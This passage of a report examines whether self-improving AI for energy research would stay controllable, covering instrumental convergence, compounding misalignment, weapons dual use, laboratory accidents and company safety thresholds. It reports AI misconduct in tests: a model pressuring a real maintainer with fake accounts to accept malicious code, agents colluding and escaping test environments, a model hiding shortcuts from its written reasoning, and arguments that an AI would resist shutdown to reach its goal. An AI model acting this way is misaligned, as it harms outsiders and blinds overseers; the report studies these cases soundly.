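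Erdil's full automation would presumably include factories and building sites, so it could also shorten the later stages, but his median date for it is ten years after Patel's. He expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but installing a reactor's cooling system is considerably harder.

### What to measure

Benchmarks of AI ability can show whether Patel or Erdil is closer to right about AI research, but not how fast energy technology will arrive. The most useful measurement for predicting that would be how long energy projects take at each stage from the first working device to wide use.

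An energy agency could estimate how long projects take without waiting decades for today's projects to finish. It could measure how long projects currently spend on pilot production, qualification tests, permits and construction, and add the stages together. Demographers calculate life expectancy in a similar way, using this year's death rates at every age instead of following newborns for 80 years. The agency would have to include projects that are stuck, since counting only those that finish a stage would make progress look too fast. It should also record how many scaled-up candidates reach the market, because fewer failures could save more time than faster stages.

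If AI shortened only discovery, the total time for a project like the hypothetical battery would fall from 20 years towards 16 but no lower, as the simple bottleneck argument predicts. A total well below 16 would mean the later stages were getting shorter too. If the time fell mainly at factories and building sites where AI or robots had taken over the work, that would support Forethought's and Epoch's emphasis on physical automation. Kapoor and colleagues would have the better explanation if it fell mainly where governments had changed their procedures.

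Permits and construction dates are often public, so an agency could start with those. Failed scale-ups would be harder to count, because companies rarely announce them.

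## Would a self-improving system stay under control if its task were energy research?

Many researchers who study AI risk think a capable enough system could escape human control while pursuing almost any goal, even a harmless one like building better batteries or fusion plants, because of what it would need to reach that goal. Evidence from real models now supports parts of this argument, but other parts are still theoretical.

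### From a harmless goal to loss of control

A self-improving system has to write software, design experiments and judge results. Those skills are useful for far more than batteries, and the system would still have them if it were asked only about electrolytes. There is some evidence that such skills transfer between fields, as Weco AI's agents improved on AI research tasks and then also did better on a weather simulation. Socher's plan depends on this transfer, so if his system were useful for energy research, its abilities would not be limited to energy.

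The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system can reach most goals more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea "instrumental convergence". In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI systems that do science. They argue that self-preservation and acquiring resources are rational ways for such a system to achieve its main objective, whatever that is. Like IFP, they expect physical testing to become the main bottleneck.

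Energy research would give a system plenty of reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if it did not value power for its own sake. In the earlier example of a laboratory that tests 1,000 battery cells at once, the chance of progress in each round was 63%. With 3,000 cells it would be 95%, so a system looking for a longer-lasting electrolyte would do better with three times the laboratory space. More processors would let it run more simulations, and both the laboratory and the processors would need electricity. If someone switched the system off on day 80 of an 83-day test, it could lose the result.

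This step is still mostly theory. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals tends to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. But the theorem covers perfectly optimal agents, which trained models are not. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, once suggested that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the world's computers to do it. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the hypothesis without any such takeover. A hard goal is evidently not enough, since the system would also need the ability to seize resources and nothing in its training or surroundings to stop it.

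There is a theoretical way out, too. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a machine that wants to do what people want but is unsure what that is. Let u be the value of its plan to people, and let switching it off be worth zero. If the machine lets a person who knows u decide, the expected value is

E[ max(u, 0) ] ≥ max( E[u], 0 )

where the right-hand side is the best the machine can do by deciding alone. Suppose a plan to borrow another laboratory's furnaces is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting a person decide is worth 5, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine is certain about u, and it weakens if people often decide badly. Nobody yet knows how to train a large model so that it reliably keeps this kind of uncertainty.

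### Do small faults grow?

A simple way to write Anthropic's warning that misalignment could compound as models build their successors is

f(n) = f(0) × r^n

where f(n) is how often the model of generation n misbehaves and r is the factor by which each generation changes that rate. To take invented numbers, suppose the first model misbehaves in one task in 10,000. If r is 2, the rate after ten generations is about one in ten. If r is a half, it is about one in 10 million.

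The question is therefore whether each generation removes more faults than it adds. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible. Models might discover alignment methods people have missed or, if they found none, be wise enough to stop development. The company also says that people may be unable to build the tools needed to determine which outcome is occurring.

Nobody has measured r for models that build their own successors, but some experiments bear on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models on text from their predecessors. The later models lost rare information first and eventually produced nonsense. Other researchers prevented this by keeping the original human data in the training data, so accumulated error is not inevitable.

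Misalignment can also pass from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model on apparently harmless data that a misaligned model had generated, and the new model became misaligned too. This happened when both models had started from the same base model. A successor can therefore inherit a fault, but inheritance alone would keep r at about 1, and faults compound only if r is above 1.

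The evidence from current models in AI research is more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used four models as assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). AISI describes tests for misalignment as still at an early stage, because they have to establish whether a model would misbehave given the opportunity, which is harder than measuring what it can do.

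### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

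Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it acted this way to complete the task. The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, and because faulty instructions in some runs implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs, the model had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond the task.

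Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated responses and no internet access. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of them added, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

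The model could therefore recognise the harm when asked about it, but this had little effect on its behaviour during the task. One possible explanation is that alignment training works less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. That would be a problem for energy research, which consists largely of such tasks.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people, though for some of them this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models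 behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. If it is because they notice the test, they might behave worse in real use.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It inferred this, for example, from a file that showed only that the project used an AI coding assistant. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers catalogued favoured going ahead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this "motivated reasoning" and names a second problem, willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A research agent with the same faults might conclude, on equally poor grounds, that a laboratory's safety limit did not apply to its experiment.

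The incident is good evidence that a model can do harmful things to complete a limited task, but it is not an example of lost control. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to escape the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

Such incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's own tests and training found four incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems, and nothing else as severe. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so this can't be read as a failure rate of four in 481 million.

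Another incident, at OpenAI, fits the theory of instrumental convergence more closely. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated tests in which OpenAI had accidentally given its agents impossible tasks. More than 1,200 agents coordinated without permission, and hundreds broke out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said the agents had tried to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, not only for a specific plan to cheat. But they were still trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they had a longer-term goal.

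People share the responsibility for these cases. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents had different causes, but in each one people failed to monitor the agents.

### Hidden shortcuts and a shelved model

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, while the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would have thought it was going much better than it was.

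This result shows that training can change what a model reveals about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. It does not show that the model planned to deceive Google, and Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. People noticed this mistake because they were checking the training. If a future AI designed its successor's training, it could make a similar mistake, and the successor might seem better aligned than it was.

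*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

A newer model is therefore not always better aligned, which is what r above 1 would look like for a single generation. But a single generation doesn't establish a trend, and people were still directing the development. OpenAI's tests found the problem before release, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This doesn't show whether tests would still find such problems in a system that was better at AI research than the people testing it.

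### Socher's case against the danger

In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher says it is "totally unclear" why more intelligence should lead to wanting to kill everyone. He adds that a superintelligence would know it needed people to maintain its servers. He finds it silly to imagine an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity to make paperclips but not clever enough to realise that nobody wants to buy them.

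Socher is right that intelligence does not imply hostility, but the argument for loss of control doesn't require hostility. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was hostile to the maintainer, whose approval was a step toward solving its task. The reply about paperclips assumes that the AI's goal depends on what people want. If its training had rewarded only the number of paperclips, weak demand would give it no reason to stop. The need for maintenance workers offers some protection, but only until robots can do the work. A system could also keep people alive while preventing them from correcting it.

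An AI that never turned against anyone could still be dangerous. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen thinks the power that a superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, is a more basic danger than the system going rogue. He argues that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

Thought Economics' interviewer attributes to Socher the view that having several superintelligences would bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero. Socher replies mainly that he expects the people who want to prevent a catastrophe to have far more money and computing power than the few who want to cause one, and equally good AI.

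That is a reasonable argument about human attackers, if defenders have enough time. It is weaker if the AI systems themselves are the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so rival systems may share faults. They might also cooperate. In AISI's tests, one agent left messages offering to work with others, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. Several superintelligences would check one another well only if they had different weaknesses and little to gain from working together.

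Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, makes a more mathematical argument about defence. Attackers traditionally have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to deal with all of them. If a defender has a budget B and each weakness costs c to find and fix, the number it can deal with is

N = B ÷ c

Socher assumes that every system has a finite number of weaknesses and that AI will push the cost of fixing each one towards zero. As an invented example, a defender with $10 million can fix 10,000 weaknesses at $1,000 each. If the cost falls to $10, the same budget covers a million, which might be all of them. Socher acknowledges that the argument fails if the number of weaknesses is infinite, or if costs fall sharply for attackers but not for defenders.

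The argument works best for software, but even there, fixing weaknesses can take longer than finding them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, after which patching them became the bottleneck. In a power grid, a repair might mean replacing equipment, and c would not fall nearly as fast as the cost of intelligence.

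This approach is particularly hard to apply to a self-improving system, because each new version may have new weaknesses and its developers would have to start testing again. They would probably rely on AI for much of that testing. If that AI shared the fault they were looking for, its tests would not help much, even if they cost little.

### Supply chains, rewards and the market

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Recursive CEO Richard Socher’s 3 reasons self-improving AI won’t end in apocalypse*, reports further arguments that Socher made at a Fortune conference in December. Socher argued that robots cannot take over the world by building more robots, because even a robot factory needs supplies. He also described self-improvement as a spectrum and pointed out that it needs computing power.

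Supply chains would slow an AI's physical expansion, but they might be less of a barrier in energy research than elsewhere, because the work would give the system access to suppliers, laboratories and processors. An AI can also do harm without robots. Mythos 5 needed only an internet connection to target a real person.

Socher then argued that Recursive has enough control because it defines the rewards and environments in which its AI improves. But he also explained how rewards go wrong. In his example, a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, and the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI gives each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. The company defines the reward both times and still does not get what it wants.

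People would also find it harder to keep control of the rewards under Socher's own definition of full recursive self-improvement, in which the system can rewrite everything from its training to the software around it. If that includes the rewards, people would no longer be the only ones setting them. Otherwise, Recursive would have to protect the rewards from a system that can change the rest of itself.

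Socher suggested that Flint, an open coding model from Recursive that people can run on their own laptops, might dispel fears because anyone can inspect it. Openness does help outside researchers look for faults. But Flint is a small model, with 40 billion parameters, and researchers can learn little from its behaviour about a system that redesigns itself.

Socher is also optimistic because of the profit motive. He argued that a company that spent billions of dollars on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off because customers would not want it. OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a problem supports this. The profit motive is a weaker safeguard when a fault is hidden, as in Google's training run, or when the AI harms people who are not customers. As Lichtenberg notes, his argument also depends on someone being able to turn the AI off. Recursive could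 not do that with Flint, because the copies are on other people's computers.

Socher did concede that an AI trained to hack will get better at it, which he called "a major issue". But he opposed a general pause, which he said would mostly benefit the companies already in the lead. He added that other countries would refuse to slow down until they were ahead, and that enforcing a real ban would take totalitarian surveillance. These are serious objections to a pause, but they are not reasons to think a self-improving system would be safe. If they are correct, it is more important that the technical means of control work.

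### Would a narrower system be easier to contain?

Suleyman, who wants "humanist superintelligence" with limited autonomy, argues that AI is easier to contain if it works on particular problems. The plasma controllers used in fusion research are good evidence for this. The small network on the TCV tokamak could read sensors and set coil voltages, but it could not write software, open an account or make plans about its operators. It could still damage the machine by controlling the plasma badly, but engineers already know how to manage that kind of risk.

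Giving a general model a narrow task is much less reliable. Mythos 5 had a narrow task, but its general abilities gave it ways to go beyond that task. An energy laboratory that told such a model to work only on electrolytes would be relying on the model to follow the instruction. The laboratory could also restrict which equipment and networks the model can use, but safety would then depend on how well those restrictions worked. AISI says of its own tests that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

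It is even harder to keep a self-improving system narrow, because AI research is the skill that produces new abilities. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects as a solution some people's plan to build an AI that is expert only in AI research, use it to solve alignment, and deploy general AI afterwards. The argument for the plan is that such an AI might be easier to make safe because its task is narrower than a general AI's. An energy programme that starts by automating AI research has the same problem, since its system would have to become a capable AI researcher before it did any work on energy.

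A laboratory could instead limit what the system may improve. It might let the system retrain a model of electrolytes after every experiment while people kept control of the training method and the surrounding software. Deep Principle's MIRA worked in roughly this way when it improved a separate model of molecular properties. Such a system could become very good at predicting electrolytes without getting better at redesigning itself, but the laboratory would give up the compounding improvement that is the main attraction of Socher's plan.

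## Weapons misuse and laboratory accidents

An AI system under human control could still help someone who wanted a weapon, and it could start a laboratory fire even if all its users were peaceful. Both risks exist with today's tools, and a system that made discoveries much faster would probably increase them.

### Dual use in energy research

Knowledge or a tool is *dual use* if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Nielsen gives the example of quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern materials science but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger.

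Some institutions work on both energy research and nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Sandia have AI projects in the Genesis Mission and also work on the US nuclear stockpile. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it, but the facility exists mainly to help maintain US nuclear weapons without test explosions.

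Tomašev and colleagues point to a 2022 demonstration, done entirely on a computer, in which researchers used a drug-design model to generate toxic molecules. Removing this kind of knowledge from an AI chemist would be hard, because it has to know something about what makes compounds dangerous in order to avoid them.

### Treaties and company thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, so it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including undiscovered ones. However, its routine inspections rely on lists of known chemicals, so inspectors might have no reason to look for a new compound. The organisation that oversees the treaty held a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a working group on the subject.

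The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four kinds of severe risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic's policy requires them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under its framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats but puts nuclear and radiological ones in a category for further research.

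Companies can't easily test for nuclear risks on their own, since much of the relevant information is secret. Anthropic has worked on this testing since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

Such thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps a person, which suits a chatbot better than a system that runs a laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish the danger of giving people information from that of giving them a new capability. An AI that controls robots could do some of the skilled work itself.

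### Fusion, new reactors and proliferation

In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University examined whether fusion power could help a country acquire nuclear weapons. They considered a country that built a secret plant, secretly misused a declared one, or openly broke its commitments. A secret plant would be hard to hide because of its size and power use. A declared plant needs no fissile material, the material at the core of a nuclear weapon, so inspectors who found any would know something was wrong. A country that openly broke its commitments would start without a stock of this material, which would give others some time to respond.

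Glaser and Goldston concluded that fusion would carry a much lower proliferation risk than fission if developers designed the plants with inspection in mind. However, international inspections focus on fissile material, and how they would apply to plants that should contain none is still unsettled. The argument about secret plants also assumes that fusion machines stay large. If AI helped engineers make them small and cheap, researchers would have to redo the analysis.

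Advanced fission looks less favourable. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, reviewed the main designs in 2021 and found that many were not clearly better than existing reactors and that some would make proliferation easier. A 2023 National Academies study also found that some fuel cycles proposed for new reactors carry greater proliferation risks than the one American reactors use now. Developers reply that some of their reactors would stay sealed for years, leaving fewer opportunities to divert fuel.

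Licensing may not settle whether a technology makes weapons easier to acquire. In 2010, the American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from companies that wanted to build new kinds of fuel plant, but the commission refused in 2013. An AI that speeds up licence applications would therefore speed up a process that may not require anyone to assess this risk.

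### Materials and knowledge

The main counter-argument is that weapons depend more on controlled materials and facilities than on knowledge. The history of nuclear weapons supports this. Physicists have understood the basic principles for about 80 years, yet only nine states have the weapons, and Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. He attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the difficulty of producing fissile material. Nielsen also thinks the supply of that material is the likely bottleneck.

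But a bottleneck in materials does not make knowledge harmless. Suppose a group succeeds only if it has both the knowledge and the materials, and the two are independent:

chance of success = k × m

where k is the chance that it has the knowledge and m is the chance that it gets the materials. To take invented numbers, let m be 1 in 1,000. If AI raises k from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. It can never exceed 1 in 1,000, but it is still nine times as high as before.

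The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, because the chemical industry uses many substances that also have harmful uses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out deadly chemical attacks in the 1990s. According to Nielsen, all its attempts had limited success, although the cult had recruited people with scientific training. This suggests that practical skill was also a barrier. Tomašev and colleagues call such skill "tacit knowledge", which people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. They worry that AI connected to automated laboratories could let untrusted users do without it.

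The argument also has little bearing on governments, which can build facilities and obtain materials that a small group cannot. Anthropic's policy has included a separate, higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The difficulty of making a material also depends on current technology, which research can change. A programme to make nuclear fuel cheaper could weaken the barrier that has worked best so far.

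### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless certain conditions change. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to accept their own destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

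One of his examples is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. The physicist Leo Szilard, who really did try to stop colleagues from publishing on chain reactions, could then have persuaded few of them without explaining the danger, and each explanation would have spread the dangerous knowledge. The developers of an AI scientist could face the same problem if it found something that nobody should publish.

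A black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, could also cause that destruction by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, another test released more than twice the energy its designers had calculated. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the error was in the calculation of the energy released and not in the one about the atmosphere.

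He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The argument applies to fast discovery because more draws mean more chances to find a black ball. If each major discovery has a chance p of being one, the chance of at least one in n discoveries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, if p were 1 in 100,000 and the world made 100 major discoveries a year, the chance over ten years would be about 1%. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the chance would be about 9.5%. AI might only bring the same discoveries sooner, but people would then have a tenth of the time to prepare for each one. Nielsen thinks AI might also find dangerous technologies that people would never have found. He thinks making each AI refuse harmful requests would not be enough, because others could build or modify systems that comply.

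The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that the urn is a good model because it treats invention as essentially random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, finding the dangerous ones and leaving them alone. He compares this to a mechanic finding a fault in a car without knowing every part. He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's, but it weakens the calculation above, which assumes that researchers draw blindly. Szilard's dilemma would return, however, because a good map of dangerous technologies would itself be dangerous to publish.

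Bostrom argues that protection against every such technology would take far stronger policing and global governance, including worldwide surveillance in some cases. Other critics answer that vaccines and protective equipment can also reduce some risks, and that a state able to watch everybody might itself become dangerous. A reply in the forum discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions.

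Nielsen thinks the best sceptical answer is that institutions usually deal with problems as they arise, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. He replies that this works only if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly enough. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The risk that AI-driven energy research will produce a technology that could destroy civilization depends on which fields the AI works in. Battery research seems unlikely to produce one. Nuclear research is more worrying, and a general system built to work on every science could discover such a technology in any field.

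### When software chooses the experiment

Accidents are a more ordinary risk. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 policy review, names toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main accident risks in chemistry and materials science. Self-driving laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most incidents. A dropped dish of the electrolyte Li6PS5Cl could release some hydrogen sulfide in moist air, but a spill in a factory that handles tonnes of the electrolyte would be much worse.

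CRESt and similar systems that choose experiments favour recipes whose results are uncertain, and the hazards of an unfamiliar recipe may be uncertain too. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that models predict poorly in unexplored areas of chemistry, so an agent that trusts a bad prediction could create hazardous conditions.

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, classify such dangers by the user's intent, the scientific field and what the harm affects. A user with a harmless goal may still get a dangerous by-product, and an agent that designs reactors may overlook a possible radiation leak. They recommend training and licensing users, aligning agents better, and overseeing the tools the agents use. *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2025 as *Risks of AI scientists*. It is a position paper and does not measure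 how often these harms occur.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only questions correctly, but the best score for identifying the hazards in a scenario was 68%. GPT-4o-mini achieved that score partly because it wrote longer lists of hazards. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. Models often focused on one dramatic hazard and neglected others.

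Those models are now old, but *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 newer ones on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models had to identify hazards, explain them and plan what to do, including refusing the task if necessary. GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score, 53.7 out of 100, while trained people scored 87.3. In the more dangerous situations, even the most cautious of the listed models underestimated the risk 23% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people.

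One reason was that the models paid too little attention to transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. Multiple-choice tests were also a poor guide to safety. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both got 73.2% on them, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which may do better. Neither study measured accidents. A laboratory can also add sensors and fixed limits that do not depend on the model's judgement.

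### Recorded damage

The best-documented damage in a self-driving laboratory came from human programming mistakes. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024) that the glass door of a dosing machine in the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Their tool checks each command against rules, such as one that forbids a robot arm from entering a machine whose door is closed.

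A colleague planted bugs in the code for a cheap replica of the laboratory, as an inexperienced programmer might. The tool caught every mistake involving the door but at first missed a collision between two robot arms, because the arms did not share a coordinate system. The researchers then let only one arm move at a time or gave each its own space. They also warn that stopping an experiment can be dangerous, for example if it leaves an arm holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it.

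Robots can miss hazards that a person would see. *PREVENT* (2025) explains that the sensors mobile robots use for navigation do not detect small obstacles such as vials, contaminated gloves or spills. The robots also carry lithium-ion batteries, which can explode in a fire. *Chemist Eye*, a monitoring system from 2026, uses cameras and an AI model to warn people and steer robots away from a possible fire. In tests with data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 88% at spotting hazards, so it would be better used alongside smoke alarms than in place of them.

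There is no well-documented case of a fire or toxic release that began because an AI chose a dangerous experiment. The closest recorded case is a 2021 fire in a London grocery warehouse where three robots collided. About 100 firefighters attended, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns that future accidents in automated laboratories could range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

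The clean record is only weakly reassuring, because few such laboratories exist and they may not report minor accidents. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 experiments a day and has no fire in its first 10,000, which takes about a month. The rule used for the coated fuel particles implies that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 experiments, or about 33 fires a year.

An experiment can also be permitted without evidence that it is safe. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose and ordered measurements on a chemical instrument within limits people had approved. The checks controlled which actions reached the instrument but did not assess whether the proposed experiment was hazardous. This agent only measured samples and did not make any. For riskier experiments, its developers suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before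 people approve the limits.

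## Safeguards such a programme would need

A programme that built a self-improving AI for energy research would need safeguards on how the system improved itself, handled knowledge useful for weapons, and ran experiments. The published rules for self-improvement are the most detailed, but the companies that wrote them mostly judge their own compliance. Laboratory rules are older and apply to more organisations, but they were written with human chemists in mind.

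### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined a point at which AI that speeds up AI research needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them.

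Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is lower, at twice the pre-AI pace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. The company said it would review the safety of models at these levels both before using them widely in-house and before releasing them.

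The gap between a twofold and a fivefold threshold matters now. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but its researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which puts the speed-up at about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Anthropic is therefore close to its own threshold and far from OpenAI's, although the two companies measure from different baselines.

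*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold comes too late. If "several months" in its definition means six, a company at five times the normal pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before it had to stop, and more if it kept accelerating. OpenAI has also not defined a generation of models or explained how to tell that two improvements are equal in size. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but nobody outside OpenAI tested its ability to improve AI. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection.

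The critique recommends a limit that outsiders can measure. Development would stop once AI could complete tasks that take a person two months, succeeding half the time, as measured by an independent body. The critique describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary, but a company would find it harder to dispute whether it had exceeded this kind of limit.

### The first test of a stop rule

No company has announced that it stopped work because a model reached its top threshold for self-improvement. The nearest precedent is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its upcoming Astra model might be "Critical" for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the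 rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

The rule evidently had some effect, since it delayed OpenAI in a close race, but OpenAI was also rewriting it. The company said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but outsiders get fairly weak assurance from limits that a company can revise when it reaches them.

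A threshold also works only if the company realises that a model is near it. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The people who make such estimates may also have lost some influence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

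OpenAI has since made its requirements stricter and now monitors all reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's goal is for this documentation to be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear regulators expect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

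The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that these requirements can stop a product. They would be less effective for an energy programme if they applied only at release, because a company could keep a self-improving system in-house and sell only the materials it discovered. In that case, the protections for research and internal use would matter most.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

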